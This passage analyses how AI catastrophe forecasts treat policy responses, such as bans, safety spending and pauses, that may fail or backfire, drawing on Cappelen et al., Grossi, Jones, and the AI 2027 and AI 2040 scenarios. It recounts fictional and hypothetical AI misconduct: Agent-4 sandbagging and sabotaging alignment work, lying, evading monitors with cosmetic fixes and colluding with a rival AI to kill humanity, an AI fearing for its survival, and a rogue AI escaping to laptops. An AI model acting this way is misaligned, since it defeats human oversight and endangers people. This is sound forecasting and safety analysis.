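They reject the strong optimist's numbers as too confident and conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. For example, someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus happens must still be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would succeed to get the risk below 5%.

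The ban is the policy response in this model. Its chance of failing can't exceed 100%, so if the other three numbers stay fixed, including a ban can't raise the result, and even a 1% chance of one lowers it slightly. The cultural plateau fan's 30% chance of a ban reduces the risk from 68.4% to 47.9%. None of the rows shows what happens to the later layers if governments try a ban and it collapses.

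Cappelen and colleagues do describe a different response that backfires. They think accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban, because an accident could persuade governments that AI is dangerous and give them something specific to agree on. In their example, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. With no disaster to prompt a ban, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that safety advocates should prepare to use accidents to win a ban. They don't recommend causing accidents, and they accept that preventing any particular one may hardly change the chance of a ban.

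In the product, this example would show up as a lower chance of a ban in worlds with good safety technology. The table has no row in which one layer weakens another in this way.

Grossi's central criticism of linear models of this kind, in *What are the odds?* (2025), is that they miss "reflexivity", his term for cases in which an assessment of risk changes the risk. For example, a warning shot could push governments towards a ban, and funding for AI research could dry up. If powerful AI still arrived, more slowly and mainly by improving itself, researchers would not have kept up. Their methods of control would be out of date, and oversight would be more likely to fail. Grossi adds that alignment could also suffer, because an AI system that learned how hard humanity had tried to prevent its existence might conclude that people threaten its survival.

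The argument about oversight is stronger than the one about alignment. It requires only that a ban hold back safety researchers more than it holds back whoever eventually builds the AI, which depends on how governments write and enforce the ban. The argument about alignment also requires that the AI system care about its own survival and treat a past policy as evidence of a present threat.

As a precedent, Grossi suggests one might argue that nuclear accidents led countries to cut research on reactors, which left them with older and less safe designs. Grossi gives no data on reactor safety to support this. Cappelen and colleagues cite the same accidents as a hopeful sign that a shock can restrain a technology. Both could be right, because a shock could restrain a technology and also make what remains of it more dangerous.

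An illustrative calculation can add the missing link between a failed ban and the later layers. If each of the four layers fails half the time, the risk is 6.25%. If a failed attempt by governments to impose a ban raises the chance of failure to 70% for alignment and, once alignment has failed, to 70% for oversight, the risk becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 12.25%, nearly double.

If nobody attempts a ban, only three layers remain and the no-response baseline is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. Attempting a ban with an even chance of holding barely lowers the risk in this example, because the damage it does when it fails nearly cancels the protection it gives when it holds. The next table varies the damage. Its last column gives the break-even probability, which is the chance of breakdown at which attempting the ban leaves the risk at 12.5%.

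| Failure rate of each later layer after a broken ban | Risk if the ban has an even chance of holding | Break-even probability of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no damage) | 6.25% | None below 100% |
| 60% | 9.0% | 69% |
| 70% | 12.25% | 51% |
| 80% | 16.0% | 39% |

A ban can also fail because nobody attempts it, in which case it does no damage to the later layers. If half of the failures are of this kind and half are broken bans with the 70% rates, the overall risk is 9.25%. An estimator who thinks of "no ban" only as business as usual will miss the damage that broken bans do.

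Grossi also argues for a risk above 6.25% without assuming that any response does harm. If AI becomes powerful enough to need oversight, people will probably rely on other AI systems to provide it, and those systems must be aligned too. Suppose a forecaster gives oversight a 50% chance of working and thinks success is equally likely to come from methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment fails, only the methods that don't need aligned AI can work, so the chance of success falls to 25% and the risk of doom rises to 9.4%. Adding a third kind of oversight, which depends on a successful ban, raises the risk to 10.4%. Both figures rely on the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one of them. Grossi acknowledges that this principle is controversial. The figures also assume that the forecaster's 50% was an estimate for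 oversight in general. If it was already an estimate for oversight after alignment has failed, as the formula requires, it needs no adjustment.

Dung (2025) argues in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that the method may also overestimate the risk, because the four stories may not cover every way to survive. For example, many superhuman AI systems might coexist, with none able to take over. Grossi shows how sensitive the total is to such omissions. Adding one layer for unknown survival stories, with a 50% chance of working, halves the risk from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If that layer contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk drops to 0.4%.

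In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They also acknowledge that an AI race could lead the United States and China into nuclear war before anyone builds extremely powerful AI, and say that their taxonomy was never meant to cover every way humanity might fail to survive. That limit is reasonable for a forecast of AI takeover, but the product is not an upper bound on the risk of all catastrophes that AI development might cause, because it leaves out a harm that a policy response could bring about directly.

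### What correct conditioning already covers

Both chains have a good defence against the charge of one-sidedness. Grossi accepts that interdependence between the layers leaves the formula for doom unchanged. The formula already includes the probability that alignment fails given that the ban has failed, and this probability is higher if failed bans damage alignment. In the example above it is 70%, and multiplying the correct numbers gives 12.25% with no extra term, so the mistake in the 6.25% figure would be in the inputs.

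The same is true of Carlsmith's premises. By the law of total probability, the chance of premise 5 is an average over everything that governments and companies might do once the first four premises are true:

P(5 | 1–4) = Σ P(r | 1–4) × P(5 | 1–4, r)

where r runs over the possible responses, including harmful ones. An estimator who has thought about all of them can report a single number, and that number will contain crash programmes and botched bans in the right proportions.

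Two hypothetical estimators both think that governments have an even chance of reacting on a massive scale after a trillion-dollar AI failure, and that without such a reaction premise 5 has a 50% chance of being true. The first thinks a massive reaction would lower this to 30%, and so reports an average of 40%, the same as Carlsmith. The second agrees, except that one massive reaction in four backfires and raises the chance to 70%. A massive reaction then leaves the chance at 40% on average, and the overall figure is 45%. With Carlsmith's other premises unchanged, the first gets a total of 5.1% and the second 5.8%. Both chains contain the same premises, so a reader would have to ask the estimators which responses they had in mind to explain the gap.

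It is hard to say whether real estimators think more like the first or the second. Carlsmith warned that people may struggle to imagine the earlier premises being true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. At a workshop on the Analytica model, participants listed the kinds of world that an estimate for premise 4 has to average over. These were worlds where people have already used aligned AI for defence, where warning shots have led to strong responses, where AI has advanced too fast for any response, and where every system is misaligned despite slow progress. The list has no world in which the response made things worse. That is slight evidence, from one discussion, that harmful responses come to mind less easily than helpful or absent ones. Sleepwalk bias has the opposite effect, since an estimator who forgets that people will react leaves out the helpful responses too.

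Even if every input is right, the defence is limited because the product doesn't isolate the effect of a ban, just as the gap between "pause" and "no pause" branches doesn't isolate the effect of a pause. A world that fails to agree on a ban is probably one in which governments distrust each other and companies cut corners, and oversight would do badly there anyway. The failure rates of the later layers could then be 70% even if the attempted ban did no damage. The headline forecast of 12.25% would still be sound, but a government couldn't use it to work out whether attempting a ban raises or lowers the risk.

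### Safety spending that can fail but not backfire

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) examines what share of GDP a society should give up to lower that risk. It assumes a starting level of risk rather than forecasting one. An equation determines the effect of this response, and no inputs within its ranges can make the effect harmful.

A representative person divides their income between consumption and *x*, the amount they spend on reducing the risk. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period of several years, and the chance of extinction is

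δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. As spending rises, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving (1 − φ)δ₀, the part that spending cannot remove. *N* is the number of people and α measures how effective their spending is. Jones sets α using a more intuitive quantity, ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on reducing it.

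| Quantity | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Spending is at its best level when another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the reduction in risk that the dollar would buy. At the baseline values, this level is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share is high because US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person, even if future generations are given no weight.

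Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the best share was at least 1% in 86.5% of the simulations. Jones concludes from these results that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered.

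In this model, spending can waste money but cannot raise the risk, because the exponential term can only fall as *x* rises and the ranges for φ and ξ include no negative values. In the third of simulations where the best choice is to spend nothing, the risk is too small or the spending too ineffective to be worth the cost.

A simple way to allow for harmful spending is to widen the range of φ. If φ ranged from −0.5 to 1, it would be negative in a third of the simulations. Spending would increase the risk in those simulations, so the best choice would be to spend nothing. The other two thirds would look just like the original simulations. Average optimal spending would fall from 8.1% to 5.4% of GDP, and spending at least 1% of GDP would be justified in 43% of simulations, no longer a majority.

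This still flatters the response, because the person in each simulation knows the value of φ before deciding. If spending is harmful, they don't spend. A real government would have to choose without knowing. Since well-being in the model depends on the average risk, its uncertainty about the sign can go straight into the equation. Suppose there is a probability *h* that spending adds as much risk as it would otherwise have removed. The effect is the same as replacing φ with φ(1 − 2h). Solving the model again with the other baseline values unchanged gives these illustrative results:

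| Chance that spending raises the risk | Effective φ | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 15.8% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 13.4% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 10.3% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 5.9% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0% |

The 5.9% in the fourth row is also Jones's figure for the case in which spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. A 30% chance of backfire therefore leads to the same budget as a much less effective form of spending. Spending stops being worthwhile when the chance of harm reaches about 38%. It would still reduce the average risk until that chance reached 50%, but above 38% the reduction is too small to justify the lost consumption.

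The best share of GDP to spend falls less if the possible harm is smaller. Rethink Priorities' 2023 defaults include a 30% chance of raising the risk, by 30% as much as a success would lower it. With those proportions, the best share would be 10.5%, still far above 1%. At the baseline values, Jones's main conclusion therefore holds with a moderate chance of backfire, but not if harm is nearly as likely as benefit and about as large.

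One can defend the original equation by defining "mitigation" as only spending that lowers the risk. That works for a small budget that goes to carefully chosen research, but it is harder to maintain for 1% of US GDP, roughly $300 billion a year. Much of that money would probably go to AI companies, the main employers of the relevant researchers, and a company that receives money for safety can move some of its own funds to making its models more capable.

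Extra money for AI companies may raise or lower the risk, depending on the market they are in. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In their model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the risk of doom if AGI arrives on one side of a critical market size and lower it on the other. Above that size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. To allow for this, φ in Jones's equation would have to depend on who receives the money and what their rivals do next.

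## Race and restraint branches in AI 2027 and AI 2040

A scenario forecast can describe who responds to the danger, what their rivals do next, and which of those steps make things worse, all of which a single policy parameter has to compress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published two long scenarios. AI 2027 is a prediction that splits into a race branch and a slowdown branch. AI 2040 recommends a course of action and presents four alternatives. The group has also estimated how likely governments are to follow the recommendation.

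### One vote, two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over most of its research during 2027. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. In September, researchers find warning signs in OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4. It does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting the topics of deception and AI takeover where there is no reason for them to appear. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. After a public backlash, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives.

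The committee must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers warn of a serious chance of AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down. The decision looks close because two members switching sides would change the outcome, but the 6–4 votes don't mean that either result has a 60% probability.

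If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty, but the US president sees no reason to stop while the US is winning. Both countries build up AI-run arms industries. In 2029 they make peace and replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, which is really a bargain between the two misaligned systems. The new system kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

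If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The researchers catch isolated copies telling contradictory lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. It then trains more transparent systems that reason in readable English. The first of these speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead. To win it back, the president makes the five trailing American AI companies close their most advanced projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. American cyberattacks eventually slow the Chinese project by 40%. In April 2028 OpenBrain builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at everything. This time the alignment work has succeeded, and humans stay in control.

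The endings are named after one decision, but each contains both helpful and harmful responses. The race ending has an arms-control deal, which removes the last rivalry between two systems that are both hostile to humanity. The slowdown ending has something close to nationalisation, a cyberwar and a robot arms race. DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind, so China's leaders settle for a quick alignment method, which fails. American pressure therefore helps make the Chinese project more dangerous, even in the ending that goes well. Readers can dispute any of these links, which is hard to do with Carlsmith's 65% for his fourth premise, because that single number includes harmful reactions without showing them separately.

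### A slowdown written to succeed

The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. According to the web version, the team then asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point and wrote the slowdown ending to fit, so that ending had a good outcome by design.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained why AI 2027 has two endings in an August 2026 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team wanted to see what success would look like and which decisions separated it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident of disaster than they were. When the interviewer said the team thought the race ending was more likely, Lifland did not dispute it.

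The slowdown ending is therefore one of the better outcomes that could follow a vote to slow down, and a forecaster needs the average risk across all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the race has a 60% chance of happening and, if it happens, an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The slowdown happens otherwise, and has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe because a few months may not be enough to solve alignment. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 64%. A reader who took the published ending as typical, and so gave the slowdown no risk, would get 48%. Lifland said that the authors hold different probabilities for how a slowdown like this would go, so there is no agreed team figure for its risk.

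For a while the team tried to write a slowdown that would still end well if two or three months proved too short. Lifland said they struggled to produce anything realistic because the geopolitical assumptions needed to gain more time were hard to make. He thinks the whole team would agree that the people in the published slowdown ending could not have been very confident of success.

This failure is some evidence that long restraint deserves a low branch weight, since experienced forecasters were looking for a plausible route to it and wanted to find one. It is not strong evidence, though, because how hard a story is to write depends partly on the writers. In 2026 the same group published a story in which restraint lasts about a decade, but that story assumes that the US government follows the group's advice.

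Lifland also described a problem that affects any branch written as a story. If writers choose the most likely event for each month, the story becomes too normal. An event with a 3% chance each month would never be included, although it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. A sudden treaty or a war could easily be such an event. But any particular surprise is improbable, so critics can seize on it if writers include it. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

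### Five options for an American president

The AI Futures Project released AI 2040 on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its main recommendation, a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has five options. Kokotajlo went through them later that month in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

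| Option | What the United States does | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| D ("default") | Lets companies automate AI research as fast as they can and puts AI in charge of more and more | Race |
| C ("burn the lead") | Adds safety rules that cost no more than a few months | Race with a smaller lead |
| B | Spends the lead on safety, as in C, and sabotages Chinese AI to keep it behind | Race and open conflict |
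| S ("shut it all down") | Stops AI development | Agreement to stop |
| A | Slows development for about a decade under mutual inspection | Agreement to slow down |

These letters don't match the ones Greenblatt used in 2025 for levels of effort to prevent AI takeover, where the least careful option is Plan E rather than Plan D.

Plan A has four principles. Countries ban the runaway improvement that could follow once AI automates AI research. Companies publish what happens in their research data centres so outside experts and rival governments can spot dangerous work. Several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that none gains overwhelming power. Each side can destroy the data centres built since the deal if the other abandons it. In the scenario, development stops for about six months in 2029 while inspectors set up, resumes cautiously, and stops again in the mid-to-late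 2030s at roughly the level of top human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would have.

The group wrote shorter stories for the other options. In the stories for Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States will not let China check American compliance. A president could therefore seek a deal and still end up in any of these three plans, so the probability given to Plan A depends on China's choices as well as those of the United States.

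Plan D is a poor substitute for a no-response baseline because it includes a policy response. The government works with AI companies to build weapons and robot factories because it fears that China will do the same. This response to AI's perceived strategic importance probably raises the risk. A forecaster who measured the other plans against Plan D would therefore credit them with avoiding harm that the response itself caused.

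### What a change in branch weight does

80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens.

A headline probability also needs the risk if Plan A does not happen. Kokotajlo considers loss of control more likely than not under current race conditions, which could mean anything above 50%. The illustrative calculation below uses 75%, which is also Greenblatt's estimate for Plan E. If *w* is the weight on Plan A,

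headline = w × 15% + (1 − w) × 75%

Raising *w* from 5% to 20% lowers the headline risk from 72% to 63%. This drop of 9 percentage points is the 15-point increase in *w* multiplied by the 60-point difference in risk. Other assumptions about the alternatives would give different results.

| Risk without Plan A | Headline if Plan A has a 5% chance | Headline if it has a 20% chance | Fall in points |
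|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53.0% | 47.0% | 6.0 |
| 75% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 9.0 |
| 90% | 86.3% | 75.0% | 11.3 |

In every row, most of the headline risk estimate comes from the risk without Plan A, which the group has stated least precisely. A forecaster who starts at 72% would still be well above 50% after quadrupling the chance of Plan A, the group's preferred policy.

Uncertainty about the weight does not by itself change the headline estimate. A forecaster who thinks 5% and 20% are equally good estimates of the weight can use their average, 12.5%, and report 67.5%. Averaging works here because the formula is linear in *w*, unlike the conversion from log-odds to probability. It fails if the weight is linked to the risks, for instance if governments are more likely to agree in worlds where AI is harder to align.

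The calculation also takes Plan A's extra probability evenly from all the alternatives. If Plan A instead gained 15 points entirely from a shutdown that carried a 10% risk, the headline risk would rise by 0.75 points. That case is plausible. In a reply to a reader of its announcement, the AI Futures Project wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The reader thought that regulating AI research while letting it continue would hardly lower the risk of extinction. On that view, the two branches are about equally dangerous, and the probability of Plan A barely affects the headline risk.

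By 3 August, less than a month after publication, Kokotajlo had changed his view of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, according to Lawfare's introduction to an interview recorded that day. In the interview, he calls it very encouraging that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had since signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. That would be a reason to raise his estimate. With the illustrative 75%, each percentage point added to the probability of Plan A lowers the headline figure by 0.6 points.

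The deal in AI 2040 begins in 2029, but Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so by his estimate there is about an even chance that the deal as written would come too late. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. He thinks this would be more plausible and a better strategy, partly because a breakthrough could come before the talks conclude.

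### Whether the two risks are comparable

Subtracting 15% from 75% makes sense only if both figures refer to the same kind of catastrophe. Greenblatt's 75% is the risk of AI takeover. Kokotajlo's 15% is the risk of "total catastrophe", and his list of the main dangers also includes extreme concentration of power and a third world war. If 5 of the 15 points came from dictatorship or war, the risk of takeover under Plan A would be 10%, and the same shift in weight toward Plan A would lower the overall takeover estimate by 9.75 points instead of 9.

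The forecast's end date could matter more. Superintelligence arrives in 2030 without Plan A's deal and in 2040 with it. A forecast that stopped at 2035 would include the most dangerous years of the race but not those of Plan A, so it would count some postponed risk as prevented. A fairer comparison could follow both branches for the same number of years after superintelligence, or use an end date late enough to cover the dangerous years of both.

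The two published numbers may also describe different branches. The 5–20% probability covers Plan A "or something like it", while the 15% risk is for Plan A. Looser versions are more likely to happen and may be more dangerous. In the group's role-play exercises, games that began with an agreement in principle on Plan A went better on average, but a cruder version without research transparency went badly. If looser versions made up half of the branch's probability and had a 40% risk, the average risk in the branch would be 27.5%. Raising the branch's probability from 5% to 20% would then lower the illustrative headline figure by 7.1 percentage points.

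Scott Alexander co-wrote AI 2027 and wrote some of AI 2040. His Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* says the scenario assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they stand to gain. If the 15% estimate depends on this assumption, it is too low for a Plan A carried out by an American government that makes the usual mistakes.

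### One risk figure for a whole branch

The 15% for Plan A combines several ways of failing, without a breakdown of how much each contributes to the risk. Kokotajlo's main worry about Plan A is that regulators will mistakenly approve a dangerous AI system, most likely in the early years, when they have had little time to learn. His second worry is that the deal will break down.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for domestic regulation, also discusses regulatory error. Under one regime it considers, the government would assess how risky each company's work is and set limits accordingly. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient, and could advance when they had a strong safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe. The project considers this regime ideal if implemented well, but risk assessments are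 subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage under it than under simpler regimes.

In a forecast, that regime should have at least two branches. As an illustration, if the baseline risk of catastrophe is 60%, a well-run regime might cut it to 30%, while a badly run one might raise it to 70% because official approval would reassure people who might otherwise have stopped a dangerous system. With a 20% chance of bad management, the average risk is 38%. The regime lowers the average risk as long as the chance of bad management is below 75%, so on these numbers it is worth having even if it is somewhat more likely than not to be badly run. A forecaster who thought false reassurance did more damage would get a lower threshold. The race ending of AI 2027 shows how false reassurance might arise, when an oversight body accepts cosmetic fixes as a solution.

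Kokotajlo accepts that regulators could misjudge the danger under Plan A, but argues that any plan to build superintelligence has this problem. In his view, Plan A at least gives regulators more time and lets rival companies, academics and foreign governments challenge a weak safety case. He says someone who is very afraid of regulatory error should choose Plan S.

Kokotajlo's main objection to Plan S is that a shutdown probably wouldn't last. Alexander adds that inspectors might miss about 1.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project could use them to reach an intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement of AI, in a little over a decade. Ordinary progress could also make dangerous training possible on university-scale hardware. These are reasons to give a shutdown branch some risk, but they don't show that it is riskier than Plan A. Kokotajlo says he might prefer something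 like Plan S if he became convinced that agreements could last for decades.

### Detail, advice and missing options

AI 2040 gives the most detail to Plan A, a branch it considers at most 20% likely. Plan A gets a year-by-year story and more than a dozen supplements. The short stories, including the one for Plan S, have less detail and end without a clear outcome. A reader could easily come away with a vivid idea of Plan A and only a vague idea of the branches that share the other 80% or more.

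The mixture of advice and prediction makes the weights even harder to judge. Kokotajlo says that everything in AI 2040 is a prediction except the main recommendations, and regrets that the team didn't make the division clearer. For example, the United States in the scenario pays its citizens a dividend from the AI economy and gives foreigners a smaller one. The dividend reflects a recommendation, but the smaller payment to foreigners is mainly a guess about what politicians would do, and Kokotajlo would like it to be larger.

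A forecaster can use the predicted parts to estimate what would follow if governments took the advice, but the advice is not evidence that they will take it. Kokotajlo considers a major deal with China, a significant slowdown by the companies and full research transparency all unlikely, with transparency probably the least likely. For illustration, even if each had a 50% chance once the previous one was in place, the chance of all three would be 12.5%, the midpoint of the published range.

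The race ending of AI 2027 was the team's best guess when it wrote the scenario. The slowdown ending is equally vivid, but it is neither a best guess nor a recommendation. The team endorses choosing to slow down rather than race, but rejects many of the later decisions in both endings.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement points out that none of its five options has the US government take over the AI companies, although the political motives for doing so are strong and the legal means exist. The omission is odd because the slowdown ending of AI 2027 comes close to such a takeover. If a takeover has a 10% chance, a forecaster who uses only the five options has to spread that 10% among them. This changes the headline risk estimate unless their average risk happens to match that of a takeover.

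### Four scenarios without weights

One of the four scenarios that Barnett and Scher rated is a national project. Of the other three, Light-Touch resembles Plan D, Threat of Sabotage has something in common with Plan B, and Off Switch and Halt resembles Plan S. None closely matches Plan A, in which countries keep developing AI together under inspection.

Barnett and Scher arrange the scenarios in a tree of ways AI governance might develop. The tree has no branch weights and assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step. One scenario can lead to another, so they are closer to stages than to strict branches. Off Switch and Halt itself has two stages. Countries first build the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and may later use it to impose a global moratorium until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely.

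A forecaster therefore has to weight whole paths through the tree and accumulate the risk along each one, rather than weight the four scenarios separately and add up the results. Suppose the world has a 10% chance of catastrophe during a Light-Touch period, then a 20% chance while countries threaten to sabotage one another, then a 5% chance during a halt. The chance of getting through all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 68.4%, so this path has a 31.6% risk of catastrophe even though it ends in the scenario that Barnett and Scher rate safest. Kokotajlo's 15% for Plan A likewise covers only the risk once the plan is in place, so any earlier catastrophe counts toward the other branches.

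## Pauses that break down and leave the risk higher

A pause in AI development can end early and leave the world in more danger than if nobody had paused. A forecast branch that assumes restraint can therefore include both pauses that lower the risk and pauses that raise it, and a forecaster who gives that branch one risk figure has to average over both. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of AI 2040's co-authors, warns that premature or badly governed slowdowns can be "net negative". They can use up the political will for a later attempt, give away a lead over rivals, or leave more computing power for the race that follows.

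The same author still expects a crude slowdown to be better than none. The post puts the chance of a "great future" at 95% after a ten-year slowdown run as AI 2040 recommends, 50% after ten years of harsh limits on compute alone, and 20% with no slowdown. These figures don't translate directly into probabilities of catastrophe, because a future can fall short of great without being catastrophic. The post also cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years.

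### Why a resumed race runs faster

Under Plan A, countries restrict AI research but keep building data centres. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo gave the example of a country that is one year from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the country might be only a month away, because it would have far more chips. Researchers and regulators would have a month instead of a year to notice mistakes.

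*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how much faster an intelligence explosion could be after a pause breaks down. In AI 2040, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. After a breakdown in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times (5²) as fast as in 2030, and after a breakdown in 2040, about 600 times (5⁴) as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and about a day in the second.

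The second figure is probably too extreme. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some research steps take a fixed time. If an experiment takes a week to show results, extra chips won't produce them sooner. Kokotajlo's own example implies a 12-fold speed-up by 2033, about half of Forethought's. But the argument holds even if the speed-up is much smaller than 600-fold, because people would still have less time to respond.

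Under Plan A, algorithms accumulate along with chips. Companies publish new ones, including those regulators consider too dangerous to use, so a country that abandoned the deal could start using the banned ones immediately. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to go first if it feared another was about to.

Forethought adds that the damage depends on how high the risk was to begin with. If an intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of causing extinction, speeding it up could hardly raise the risk. If the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could raise it a great deal.

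### Making new data centres destructible

Plan A's rule that each country can destroy the other's new data centres is meant to solve this problem. The United States builds its post-deal data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal collapses and one side moves to seize the other's sites, the staff destroy the chips before leaving. The chips also need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. Each side keeps a smaller reserve in "cold storage", sized in proportion to the balance of compute before the deal, so that both would return to roughly where they started if the deal collapsed.

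Forethought doubts that this would work. An intelligence explosion might finish within days, before inspectors could detect it or a rival could shut it down. A country that broke the deal could also copy its AI models to a safe place before losing its data centres. Forethought worries most that governments would choose not to carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it could stop a country from destroying a cheater's data centres, because it would lose its own in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, the enforcing country might also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, which would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

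China would have a further reason to hesitate. In AI 2040, it has 20% of the world's compute by 2040 and the United States has 35%. If China carried out the threat, the cold-storage reserves would give it 8% and the United States 80%. China would then have a tenth as much compute as the United States, down from more than half as much.

Kokotajlo wants the consequences to be severe enough that governments accept them only to stop something they fear even more. He accepts that other countries might let an American project go ahead if they thought it was probably safe. In that case, he argues, alignment research would have made real progress, and the world would still be safer than on its present course. This is a reasonable argument for expecting less danger if optimism about AI safety causes the breakdown. It is weak if an election or a war over Taiwan causes it, because neither makes AI safer.

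The power to destroy data centres could make the breakdown of a pause less dangerous, but it could also cause a crisis by giving countries a new reason to end the pause. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* gives the example of a Chinese government that decides to cripple both Chinese and American compute because the American economy depends on it more.

Forethought leans towards limiting the construction of data centres and chip factories instead, and letting algorithms improve slowly. If such a deal broke down, countries would still need time to build the hardware for a faster race. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Abundant compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but would start by limiting hardware, because it is easier to build data centres later than to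 persuade people to destroy them.

### About 100 role-play games

The AI Futures Project has also explored breakdowns through role-playing games. According to its *About Us* page, a game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Kokotajlo says the group has run about 100 games. Most begin a few months before AI systems automate AI research. Players do what they think their government, company or AI system would do. These games usually end with superintelligent AI systems that could easily take over if they were misaligned.

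About ten games began with the United States and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A. The players still had to negotiate the details and decide whether to go through with it. These games went much better on average.

Roughly two of the games that began with an agreement failed as the argument about accumulated chips predicts. Governments limited the compute available for AI development but didn't monitor how companies used it. They couldn't tell safety research from other research, so the limits slowed both, and alignment made little progress over several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, development accelerated towards superintelligence, and misaligned AI systems took over. Another game that began with an agreement ended with aligned AI systems and an American dictator, who divided the world with Xi Jinping.

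In about four of the 100 or so games, three things were happening at once when time ran out:

- An international agreement had shut down most data centres while countries worked out how to restart development safely.
- The United States, China or both were running covert projects on a small number of smuggled chips.
- A rogue AI was moving between laptops to avoid the authorities. Its escape had prompted the shutdown.

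Nobody knows how these games would have ended. Kokotajlo says that players often agree to a shutdown only after a superintelligent AI has already gone rogue, when it might be too late to contain it. A forecaster therefore could not simply count these games as pauses that held.

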